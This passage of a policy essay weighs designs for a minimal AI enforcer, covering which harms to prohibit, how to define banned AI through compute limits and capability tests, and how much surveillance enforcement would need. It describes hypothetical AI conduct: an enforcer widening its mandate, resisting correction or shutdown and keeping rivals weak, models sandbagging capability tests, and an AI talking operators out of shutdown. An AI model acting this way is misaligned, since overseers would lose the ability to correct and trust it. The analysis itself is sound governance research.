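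According to Baratta, nearly all federalists are now maximalists. Yoder quotes G. G. Grant, a priest in the American movement, who said that by 1965 the movement had also taken up hunger, disease and ignorance, "the seeds of war". Those additions bring its agenda close to Goertzel's list for the AI Nanny.

The federalists never governed, so their history is only weak evidence about how an authority would behave in office. Baratta attributes the shift partly to slow progress towards federation, which led peace workers to turn to development projects. But Grant's phrase shows how a short list of prohibitions can fail to limit an authority. Poverty, bad schools and unfair trade can all contribute to war, so an authority allowed to act on the causes of a listed harm can act on most of public policy.

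### A test for inclusion

A designer therefore needs a test that looks at the harm itself and ignores its possible causes. A harm should go on the list only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It is global, meaning that it could kill or subjugate people everywhere, wherever it began.
2. It is irreversible for civilisation as a whole. Every death is irreversible, so without this qualification an ordinary murder would meet the condition.
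3. It is impossible to deter, because some people would cause it whatever the penalty or would escape punishment by succeeding.
4. It is beyond what states can handle, either alone or through agreements they can verify.

Each condition rules out cases where a milder response would work. If a harm is local, unaffected countries can send help and take in refugees. If it is reversible, people can correct it afterwards. If penalties deter it, the police can wait to act until someone commits a crime. If states can manage it themselves, they do not need an authority above them.

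The table applies the test to seven candidates. The answers are judgements, and several would change with the technology.

| Candidate | Global? | Irreversible? | Impossible to deter? | Beyond states? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe AI | Yes, if it could escape human control | Yes, if people could not regain control | Often, since a developer may think its own system is safe | Not while states can verify what large data centres do | Include once verification fails, and only for AI this capable |
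| Engineered pandemics | Yes, for pathogens that spread easily | Yes, if enough people die | Yes, because of the apocalyptic residual | Yes, if the materials are common and defences spread slowly | Include |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, for large arsenals | Yes, for a full-scale war | Partly | Partly | Borderline |
| Invasion | Rarely | Usually not | Usually not | Partly | Leave out, unless another prohibition weakens deterrence |
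| Seizure of world power by a small group | Yes | Yes, if AI could keep the group in power | Yes, since the winners escape punishment | Yes, since the group may control a state | Include in a narrow form |
| Space claims | Yes, for very large claims | Not on paper, but perhaps once probes have settled | Not at present | Not at present | Leave out for now |
| Mistreatment of digital minds | Not in itself | The practice is reversible, but the suffering is not | Usually not | Not obviously | Leave out, possibly at great moral cost |

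This test gives little reason to forbid invasion, although aggressive war is usually on the list. Most invasions harm one region, later governments can reverse some of them, and armies and alliances deter many others. But the answer depends on what else the enforcer forbids. Nuclear weapons protect some states from conquest, and if the enforcer removes them, invasions that were too risky before may become attractive. A designer who adds one prohibition therefore has to test the others again.

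One alternative is to forbid only arsenals large enough to devastate civilisation and leave small deterrents in place. The enforcer could then leave conventional war alone, which might also make nations more willing to accept it. A commenter on the night-watchman proposal doubts that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. But many small arsenals would remain, and someone might use one.

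A ban on invasion also has a moral drawback. Another commenter asks who could intervene if a state brutally oppressed its citizens or began a genocide against a minority. A genocide within one country fails the first condition, so an enforcer that applied the test strictly and also banned invasion would block a rescue by other states without stopping the genocide. Neyman avoids this by having the night watchman prevent genocide too. A designer who does the same should record it as an exception made on moral grounds, so that it does not become a precedent for banning every serious wrong.

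A seizure of world power passes the test easily but is hard to define. To enforce a general ban on illegitimate power, the enforcer would have to judge elections, coups and emergency decrees worldwide. A narrower rule could forbid a particular means, such as building an AI system to disarm or subdue all other states. That rule would not cover national coups, even if AI made the resulting dictatorship permanent. Neyman's clause on lock-in would cover such a dictatorship, but it would also give the enforcer a say in how every country governs itself.

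The mistreatment of digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, is the most troubling case to leave out. No one knows whether such minds could suffer. If they could, and people made trillions of them, mistreating them might be the worst harm in the table. It fails the test mainly because states can pass laws against it and companies that own computers usually respond to fines. Someone who expects states to compete by offering the weakest protection could reasonably say that it meets the fourth condition. But to enforce a ban, the enforcer would have to inspect software everywhere for signs of suffering, which could require closer surveillance than any other item in the table.

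The test selects harms by whether they would leave people unable to correct their mistakes, not by how bad they are. Anyone who wants the enforcer to prevent the greatest suffering should reject the test, but they will then be designing an authority with much broader powers than a minimal singleton.

### Closed lists and open clauses

Drafters can apply the test only to dangers that someone has thought of. A world federalist in 1947 would have listed atomic bombs but probably missed engineered pathogens and AI. If the list is closed, a new danger falls outside the mandate until someone amends the list. A drafter can avoid this by adding "and comparable threats", but then someone has to decide which threats are comparable, and if the enforcer decides, it is defining its own mandate.

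A commenter on the night-watchman proposal raises a threat that shows how much can depend on this choice. A superintelligence under American or Chinese control might try to disrupt the other country's culture with propaganda. An enforcer with a closed list would have to allow this, however much damage it did. An open clause would let the enforcer step in, but an enforcer created to stop wars would then also be a censor, deciding which attempts to change people's minds are legitimate. The commenter considers the line between legitimate and illegitimate persuasion more ambiguous than others in the proposal, and thinks that drawing it slightly wrong might be more likely to cause lock-in.

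Neyman suggests two ways to settle doubtful cases. A panel of humans, AI systems or humans with AI assistance could rule on them, much as courts interpret statutes. Alternatively, the enforcer, an ASI, could follow instructions such as simulating a panel and doing what its members would agree on. A simulation would help little, because the enforcer would run it and outsiders could hardly check the result. A real panel would be better because someone other than the enforcer would decide, but its members might depend on the enforcer for most of what they know about a new technology.

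Closed lists need interpretation too. Goertzel admits that no one can specify an AI's goals precisely, and calls this a tough problem with no perfect solution. He proposes giving the Nanny the goal of staying open to suggestions that it has misread its other goals, but concedes that it might misread that goal as well.

A closed list can last longer if it describes effects instead of naming technologies. One commenter on Neyman's proposal uses the category "self-replicating weapons", which covers engineered pathogens now and would cover self-replicating nanotechnology if anyone built it. Whether a weapon copies itself is largely a question of fact, so outsiders can check the enforcer's answer. The word "comparable" gives them much less to check. But some new dangers will not fit any category, and broad categories bring the ambiguity back. The same commenter thinks the idea becomes much more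 difficult once it expands from such weapons to general peacekeeping.

Some dangers, such as an easy method of mass destruction published online, may appear faster than the list of prohibitions can be amended. The mandate could therefore let the enforcer suspend an unlisted activity for a few weeks. The suspension would end unless an outside body added the activity to the list, and the enforcer could not impose it again on the same grounds. The enforcer could still abuse this power by describing one activity in several ways, but each use would at least be public and brief. Dangers that develop over years do not need an emergency power, because there is time to amend the list.

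Leaving a danger off the list of prohibitions can be disastrous, and so can letting the enforcer widen its own mandate. If a gap in the list does not lead to immediate catastrophe, the overseers can fill it, provided no single great power can block every amendment. But an enforcer that has widened its own mandate may be strong enough to refuse correction. This favours a closed list of prohibited effects, with a short power of suspension, over an open-ended clause.

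### The self-protection clause

All of these mandates depend on the enforcer's survival. Anyone planning a serious violation would have reason to disable the enforcer first, so an enforcer that could not defend itself could not reliably stop other violations. Nozick's night-watchman state must also protect itself. As Neyman describes it, the state preserves its monopoly on violence, for example by dismantling militias that threaten its ability to protect people.

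If the founders left the clause out and asked states to defend the enforcer instead, the states would need the authority to act against challengers, so their treaty would contain the same clause. MAGIC works roughly like this, with member states cutting off chips to countries that might break the ban. Enforcing even a single prohibition could require very great force. Turchin and colleagues argue that a United Nations agency able to control AI everywhere would in effect be a world government built to contain AI. They think the agency might need cyberweapons or possibly even nuclear weapons.

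If the enforcer may forbid anything that makes it easier to disable, it can end up suppressing political opposition without exceeding its mandate. The clause covers an attack on the enforcer's computers, but also a rival ASI that could carry out such an attack, and the chips and research that might produce the rival. Encryption could hide the research, so the enforcer has a reason to restrict encryption. A political campaign to cut the enforcer's budget would weaken it as surely as sabotage would, and newspapers that criticise it make such a campaign more likely. No step looks absurd to someone who has accepted the previous one.

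How far such a ban extends depends on its exact wording. Goertzel's clause covers only technologies, so it could forbid encryption but not a newspaper article. The clause may also conflict with the planned handover, because the more intelligent AI meant to replace the Nanny would also be the technology most able to defeat it. Goertzel expects the Nanny to notice and stop anyone who tries to build something smarter than it. Research on a successor would therefore need the Nanny's permission, and the Nanny would have to tell a legitimate successor from a rival.

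Neyman's clause forbids any attempt to shut down the night watchman or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance. This exception protects opponents only if they can use those procedures in practice. Neyman thinks amending or retiring the system should be difficult and require a consensus of the major powers. A large majority of the world's people could therefore want to end it and still have no permitted way to do so.

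Self-protection can also require the enforcer to keep growing. The night watchman would allow other AI systems only up to a level it considers safe. That level would depend on its own ability, so it would have to improve itself before it could let other AI advance further. Neyman suggests that it might earn the necessary resources by taking part in the world economy. Its list of prohibitions could stay the same for decades while the system became richer and more powerful. Goertzel instead inhibited rapid self-improvement, accepting that the Nanny could not make itself dramatically more intelligent. This would impose a low limit on everyone else, since the Nanny would have to stop any technology that might overtake it.

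A narrower clause would let the enforcer resist physical attacks and cyberattacks, and block capabilities that the list already forbids. It would also state that speech, voting, budget decisions and authorised shutdown never count as threats. Before acting in self-defence, the enforcer would have to show which listed prohibition the threat would soon prevent it from enforcing. This clause would not protect the enforcer from slower dangers, such as voters gradually cutting its funding because they have forgotten why it exists. But if the enforcer could overrule voters whenever it thought they were mistaken, they would no longer control it.

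## Defining prohibited AI precisely enough to enforce

"Unsafe AI" belongs on the list of prohibitions once states can no longer verify one another's large data centres, but the term is too vague to enforce. Developers need to know before they start whether a project is forbidden, and overseers must be able to check whether the enforcer applied the rule correctly. The definition also has to keep working as the technology changes. No single definition meets all these requirements, so the more serious drafts combine several.

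*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the most detailed draft, a full treaty with commentary. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025, and a conference version followed in July 2026. States would enforce the treaty, so it would not create a singleton, but a single enforcer would need much the same definitions.

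### Outcomes

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as any AI so far above human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A similar rule might forbid any AI that could escape human control. Such definitions describe the danger itself, and they should remain usable as technology changes, because what it means to destroy humanity stays the same. But it is hard to check whether a particular system meets them.

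In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a lawyer argues that a ban has to take effect before the harm. If the law defines prohibited AI as AI that causes human extinction, it can't be applied until everyone who could enforce it is dead. The lawyer prefers laws that penalise a risky state of affairs regardless of intent. Under US export law, for example, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence even if the supplier meant no harm.

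The objection is slightly unfair to MIRI's definition, which covers an AI that *could* destroy humanity and so applies before any catastrophe. But the enforcer would still have to prove that the AI could do this, and only the catastrophe itself would prove it conclusively. "Could escape control" is also hard to apply because whether a system can escape depends partly on how well it is guarded, so the same model might be legal in a secure laboratory and illegal in a poorly secured one.

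Scher and colleagues deal with the problem of proof by adding a presumption to the treaty. A developer that exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to create ASI. The purpose of the ban is to prevent ASI, but whether a developer has broken it depends on numerical limits.

*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) asks which problems with a ban on AGI would be fatal, and whether a vague definition is one of them, given that courts use vague terms all the time. The lawyer replies that society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but could not absorb a mistake about AGI. Companies would also exploit the vagueness, much as multinationals legally avoid most of their tax, especially if the penalty were a fine they could treat as a cost of doing business.

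The legal model for such a definition is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg for 300 km. Strictly, the first two are yardsticks for inspectors and the third comes from an export-control arrangement, but they show that officials can work with exact numbers. The physics of a chain reaction also keeps the plutonium figure fairly stable, and nobody has found a comparably stable quantity in AI.

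### Training compute

The nearest equivalent is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate it before they start, and an enforcer can check it by monitoring chips and data centres. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy. Their draft sets three thresholds:

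- above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model;
- above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may carry out further training on an existing model;
- above 10^22 FLOP, developers must report a training run in advance and get approval for it.

Several models already in use took more compute to train than the highest threshold allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the threshold. Anyone can download many of these, so no treaty could recall them. The limit on further training, which is lower, would at least stop people from improving them very much.

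The paper describes its numerical limits as guesses and says that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. It sets the limits low because a limit that is too high could be disastrous. It also acknowledges that its general definition of AI may be too broad, since the definition should not cover spellcheckers.

Exact numbers still leave room for evasion. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, along with a lower one of 10^21, above which developers would have to show that they had proper safeguards. But that treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that hardly any of its operations count. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting operations both in the developer's own format and as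 16-bit equivalents, and using the higher total. However, their definitions do not expressly add up successive runs on the same model, so a developer might try to split a large run into smaller ones.

A limit on training also misses what people do with a model afterwards. Better prompting can greatly improve an old model's performance, and some newer systems perform better when they compute for longer on each question. Scher and colleagues accept this, but they concentrated on training partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to help much in creating ASI. This is probably the judgement in the draft that later progress is most likely to overturn. If models can help much, they write, the rules must also cover the use of AI, which requires more invasive controls.

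### How a compute limit ages

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes *C* FLOP to train today will take *C* / *r*^*t* after *t* years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today. It also shows how long the training would take on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

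| Years from now | Compute if efficiency improves 3x a year | Time on one H100 | Compute if efficiency improves 6x a year | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 80 years | 10^24 FLOP | 80 years |
| 5 | 4.1 x 10^21 FLOP | 4 months | 1.3 x 10^20 FLOP | 4 days |
| 10 | 1.7 x 10^19 FLOP | 12 hours | 1.7 x 10^16 FLOP | 42 seconds |

After about four years at the threefold rate, developers could match the ability of a 10^24 FLOP model without crossing MIRI's reporting threshold. At the sixfold rate, they could do so after about two and a half years. Even at the slower rate, an enforcer that kept lowering the limit to keep pace would have to police half-day runs on single chips within ten years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

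A limit of 10^24 FLOP already permits more capable models than it did when Miotti chose it in 2023. Scher and colleagues at MIRI chose the same limit two years later. If efficiency improved threefold in each of those years, their treaty would permit models that would have needed about 9 x 10^24 FLOP in 2023. They believe that their agreement would be sufficient if states adopted it today, and the conference version repeats this. But their case for these limits rests on the algorithms of mid-2025, so the claim becomes weaker with each year of delay.

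The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues put the rate at roughly sixfold, and a MIRI analysis from the same month suggested it could be considerably higher.

All these estimates describe a period in which thousands of researchers were free to look for more efficient methods. A ban on that research should slow the decline a great deal, which is the main reason MIRI's draft includes one. If the rate fell to a factor of 1.2 a year, for example, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.6 x 10^23 FLOP after ten years, and the enforcer would hardly need to move the limit.

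Even without a ban, the trend may not continue for ten years. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) it learns from. The sixfold rate leaves 1.7 x 10^16 FLOP after ten years, which is enough to train a model with 50 million parameters on about 55 million tokens, or several hundred books. Such a model seems very unlikely to match one trained on trillions of tokens, if only because it could not store as many facts. Some improvements may also help large training runs much more than small ones.

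Progress could also be faster than the trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of about 7.2, which is roughly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from much less data than AI models do, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist. An approach outside deep learning might need little compute from the start, in which case the limit would provide no warning.

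Someone therefore has to keep adjusting the number. In MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change it immediately in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless both the United States and China accept it. Another version of the text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same limits but lets a majority of a 15-member council confirm the change. A veto protects states from an overeager enforcer. However, a limit that nobody adjusts becomes more permissive every year, so a government that wants weaker rules only has to block each change.

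### Banned research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would make it significantly more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods of training AI across many sites outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs.

An international division would sort this work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. The division would check compliance mainly by tracking researchers, for example through interviews.

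This is the vaguest definition in the treaty. Researchers often cannot tell how far their own discovery will advance AI in general. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a method for machine translation, so under Article VIII it might have passed as research on an application. A sharper rule could depend on whether a method still works well when copied into an unrelated field, but researchers could find that out only after making the discovery.

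The division could therefore interpret and change the categories as the science develops, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. This keeps the ban up to date, but it also lets the body that enforces the ban redraw it, which is a serious weakness in an authority that is supposed to have a narrow mandate. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. Courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided it.

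Researchers at MIRI write that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they dislike doing it. They argue for it anyway because AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so limiting only one leaves the other open. This seems right, so a designer who finds a research ban unacceptable should not expect a compute limit to work for more than a few years.

For permitted training above 10^22 FLOP, the draft allows developers to use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors then only have to check whether a method is on the list, not judge whether it is dangerous. This is much easier to enforce, but it makes every new technique illegal at that scale until someone approves it, which is far broader than a short list of prohibitions.

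### Tested capability

An enforcer could instead forbid any AI that shows certain abilities in tests. The lawyer's examples are autonomous replication, large-scale resource gathering and systematic deception. Miotti's treaty combines its compute limits with a looser ban of this kind, on AI that achieves human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". People in 2026 would disagree about whether existing systems already do.

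Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does. They also remain useful as algorithms become more efficient, because they measure what a model can do regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But the enforcer can test a model only once it exists, and by then someone may have stolen it or it may have escaped. Testing during training would reduce this risk but not remove it.

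Tests also become outdated as AI improves. MMLU, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2020, asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent that year. In 2023 OpenAI reported about 86 per cent for GPT-4, and soon the test could barely distinguish between the strongest models. If a regulator in 2020 had made a score of 80 per cent the legal threshold for dangerous AI, it would have had to ban GPT-4 or admit that the score was a poor sign of danger.

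A more basic weakness is that the tests can show that a model has an ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. A model that copies itself to another computer clearly has that ability, but one that fails to may have been given poor instructions, or may have recognised the test and held back. A developer could even train a model to fail.

Drafters have faced a similar problem with physical objects. The 1994 US ban on large-capacity ammunition magazines covered those that held more than ten rounds and those that could readily be converted to do so. An AI rule could likewise count whatever a model can do after a fixed amount of further training and with good tools. This would make it harder for an ability to stay hidden, but failing to find one would still be weak evidence that the model is safe. Tests are probably best used to trigger stricter rules. In MIRI's draft, the technical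 body can test models that developers trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits need to change.

### Combinations of properties

In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people should not build AI that combines high degrees of autonomy, generality and capability. He is least worried about systems with only one of these properties, such as a program that bids in auctions (autonomy), a small language model (generality) or AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players (capability). He thinks systems with two of the properties need careful management. He calls the permitted kinds "Tool AI".

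This definition would leave most useful AI legal. It should also remain workable longer than a compute limit, since the enforcer can measure generality and capability against human beings, who change slowly. But the enforcer would need a scale and a cut-off for each property, and autonomy is especially hard to assess. Even after inspectors approve a model that only answers questions, users can turn it into an autonomous agent by writing a short program that feeds its answers back to it and lets it use a computer.

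Aguirre also suggests building general and highly capable systems out of several components, none of them close to AGI. People could monitor how the components worked together. Inspectors who examined each component separately would approve all of them, even if the whole system was badly designed and nobody could control it. They would have to judge the complete system and how people used it, which takes much more work than checking a reported number.

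### Purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its target mainly by purpose. Under its general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The convention also lists particular chemicals to guide inspectors, but the ban extends beyond the lists. This approach has held up well. States agreed to add Novichok nerve agents to the lists only in 2019, the year after the Salisbury poisoning, but the convention had always banned their use as weapons.

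A minimal singleton could probably copy this rule for chemical and biological weapons. The rule is less suitable for AI, because a company that wants a better office assistant and a company that wants ASI might train their models in much the same way, and the models could be equally dangerous. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to stop people from creating ASI even by accident, so it cannot rely on a developer's purpose.

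The condition about types and quantities is more useful. An enforcer could check whether the scale and data of a training run fit the developer's declared use. A system that reads medical scans, for example, should have little need to learn from millions of computer programs. This check would help with exemptions, which MIRI's draft allows for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. Either the United States or China can veto an exemption under that draft, while If Anyone Builds It's version would require two-thirds of the council to approve. Under either version, a company could try to pass off general-purpose training as medical research, and a mismatch between the training and the declared use would be evidence against the company.

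### What a proof can establish

No general procedure can analyse a program and determine whether it will ever do something forbidden, so an enforcer cannot rely on one to avoid all these proxies. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns what programs do when they run, not how they are written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no procedure can correctly sort every possible program into the two groups.

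Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever launch a cyberattack. For any harmless calculation, we could write a program that runs the calculation and then launches an attack. This program would attack only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could also determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every calculation, so the checker cannot exist.

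The theorem still allows a checker to be right about many programs and answer "don't know" about the rest. People can also prove a great deal about programs written under restrictions, such as a fixed limit on how often each step may repeat. An enforcer could therefore permit only designs that developers had proved safe. It would reject some harmless systems, but it would never have to decide about every possible program. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but checking every state of a large one would take impossibly long.

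In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that any autonomous system should come with a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. To provide one, developers would build a program to have a certain property, such as allowing a human to shut it down, and then prove that it does. At present this works for fairly short programs and simple properties. Aguirre expects AI to help people prove things about much more complex programs, including the ordinary software that surrounds an AI model and perhaps the model itself.

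A proof about an AI system covers only what has been described mathematically. Engineers might prove that a shutdown command always stops the computer running the AI. To prove that the AI will never talk the operator out of sending the command, they would also need a mathematical description of the operator, and nobody knows how to write one.

### A ceiling that moves with the enforcer

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes limiting other people's AI to what the self-improving night watchman can still supervise. Unlike the earlier definitions, this one depends on how capable the enforcer is.

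Neyman's ceiling would rise over time, unlike a compute limit, which has to fall. Countries that want powerful AI might find a rising ceiling easier to accept than a permanent ban.

Developers would have to ask the enforcer where the capability ceiling was, because they could not look it up in a treaty, and nobody less capable than the enforcer could easily check its answer. If the enforcer set the ceiling too low, it would keep potential rivals weak while appearing cautious. If it overestimated itself, it might permit a system that could defeat it. The right ceiling could also depend on how many systems there are, since an enforcer that can supervise one system at a given level might fail to supervise a million of them working together.

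Human institutions could raise a limit in a similar way without a trusted ASI, but people would have to judge the evidence. Miotti would let an international agency lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including years of success in alignment research.

An AI enforcer could work under a similar arrangement. It would recommend a ceiling on training compute and test results and publish its reasons, but only an outside body could change the ceiling. Developers would know what they were allowed to build, and a court could tell whether the enforcer had exceeded the rule. Like Neyman's panel for doubtful cases, the outside body might depend on the enforcer's expertise. The body could reduce that dependence by consulting other AI systems, although these would be less capable than the enforcer,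 and the enforcer would have audited them.

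## Estimating the surveillance and force required

Even when a prohibition is clear, an authority has to detect violations and stop them. The power this takes depends little on the number of prohibitions. Enforcing a single one might only require inspecting a few factories, or it might require putting a camera on every person alive. The power needed depends mainly on how visible the preparations for a violation are and how many people could make them. Bostrom adds that it matters how quickly someone could use the technology, and whether the preparations look different from activities nobody wants to forbid.

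### What the enforcer would have to watch

Large AI training runs are probably the easiest new danger to monitor. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues think a data centre of that size is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. An enforcer could therefore track chips from the factories to the data centres and leave nearly everyone else alone.

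Small training runs are much harder to detect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in a single server rack, and many universities and companies have good reasons to own that much hardware. The enforcer would have to search sales records and perhaps track people with the right skills. How intrusive this is depends on whom it has to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Officials could regularly interview everyone in the first group, but the last is too large for that.

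A pathogen laboratory can be small and look like any other laboratory. As long as an attack requires trained staff, scarce equipment or made-to-order DNA, the enforcer can watch laboratories and suppliers. Bostrom suggests closer screening of laboratory staff and licences for amateur biologists. The United States already vets people who handle certain dangerous pathogens, but Bostrom notes that a plotter can look for a country with laxer rules. These controls also cover microbe samples better than information. If common materials were enough to start a pandemic, the enforcer would have to watch people.

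So far, only large plants can produce the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities with inspectors, about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Most people never encounter this monitoring. However, enrichment could become easier to hide, so Bostrom advises scientists not to work on separating uranium isotopes with lasers.

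A ban on aggressive war needs a great deal of force but little new surveillance, because an army preparing to invade is hard to hide. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, commercial satellites photographed the troops gathering and the US government publicly predicted the attack, but nobody prevented it.

| Prohibited activity | Who could prepare it | What the enforcer must watch | Intrusion on ordinary people |
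|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI training runs | States and a small number of companies | Chip factories, chip sales and large data centres | Very small |
| Small AI training runs | Thousands of organisations, and perhaps individuals later | Sales records, small groups of chips and skilled researchers | Moderate, but severe if home computers become sufficient |
| Engineered pathogens | Specialists now, and perhaps many others later | Laboratories, DNA suppliers and their staff, or everyone if common materials are enough | Small now, potentially total |
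| Nuclear weapons | States with large plants | Reactors, enrichment plants and stocks of material | Very small |
| Invasion | States with armies | Troops, vehicles and supplies | Almost none |

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" describes what watching everyone might involve. Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has microphones and multidirectional cameras, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI classifies the wearer's movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" reviews the recording. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Encrypting messages would not help a plotter, because the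 cameras would record the keyboard and the screen.

To limit abuse, software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers what else such a system could do.

He supposes that the cost might fall to about $140 per person a year, and calculates that the whole system would then cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be $1.15 trillion a year. That is 0.98 per cent of world GDP in 2025, which the International Monetary Fund put at about $117 trillion at market exchange rates. If GDP is adjusted for differences in prices between countries (purchasing power parity), it is about $207 trillion and the share is 0.55 per cent. The market-rate figure is probably the better guide to the cost of cameras and servers,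 because countries trade them. But the $140 is only an assumption, and at $1,400 per person the system would cost nearly a tenth of world GDP at market rates.

Bostrom thinks that at the lower price the system would probably save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. A minimal singleton could not count on these savings, because its mandate would forbid it to report a burglary that its cameras had recorded. The public would pay the full price without getting the reduction in ordinary crime. Voters might reasonably find this absurd and want the mandate widened, which is one way that surveillance powers spread to other uses.

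### False alarms and missed plotters

Plotters are so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, or 8,200 of the world's 8.2 billion people. If the system detects 99 per cent of them, it catches 8,118 and misses 82. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it flags 8.2 million innocent people, or about 1,000 for each plotter it catches.

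If *p* is the share of plotters in the population, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the number of innocent people flagged per plotter caught is about *f* / (*d* x *p*). Bostrom guesses that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Reaching that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent. He is predicting how frightened voters would react, and does not claim that the ratio would be just.

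The table compares this with two ways of reducing false alarms. One is a second check that clears 99 per cent of the innocent people and confirms 99 per cent of the plotters. The other is to put tags only on people who cause particular concern, an option Bostrom mentions in a note. The example assumes this group makes up 1 per cent of the population and includes 90 per cent of the plotters, which is very optimistic.

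| Arrangement | Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone watched, 0.1% false alarms | 8.2 million | 82 | About 1,000 |
| Everyone watched, 0.01% false alarms | 820,000 | 82 | About 100 |
| Everyone watched, 0.1% false alarms, then a second check | 82,000 | 163 | About 10 |
| Only the listed 1% watched, 0.1% false alarms | 82,000 | 894 | About 11 |

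Both methods spare many innocent people but miss more plotters. The second check works this well only if its mistakes are different from the first's. For example, the software and the officer might both wrongly flag a vaccine researcher for the same reason, that she is growing a dangerous virus.

For the worst technologies, missed plotters matter more than false alarms. If one attacker could kill billions, a system that missed 82 plotters would be close to useless unless nearly all of them were incompetent. To have an even chance of detecting every plotter, the system could miss no more than about one in 12,000. A more sensitive system would normally also raise more false alarms.

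These numbers also depend on how often the system judges each person. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent *per day*, and independent errors, about 31 per cent of innocent people would be flagged at least once a year. There would be 8.2 million alarms a day, and if each took ten minutes to review, the stations would need about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts every day. Bostrom suggests that random groups of 100 citizens could do the first review instead. Each group would watch an anonymous recording and send it to the authorities if at least ten members thought it needed investigation. If each group reviewed one alarm a day, about a tenth of humanity would be on duty daily.

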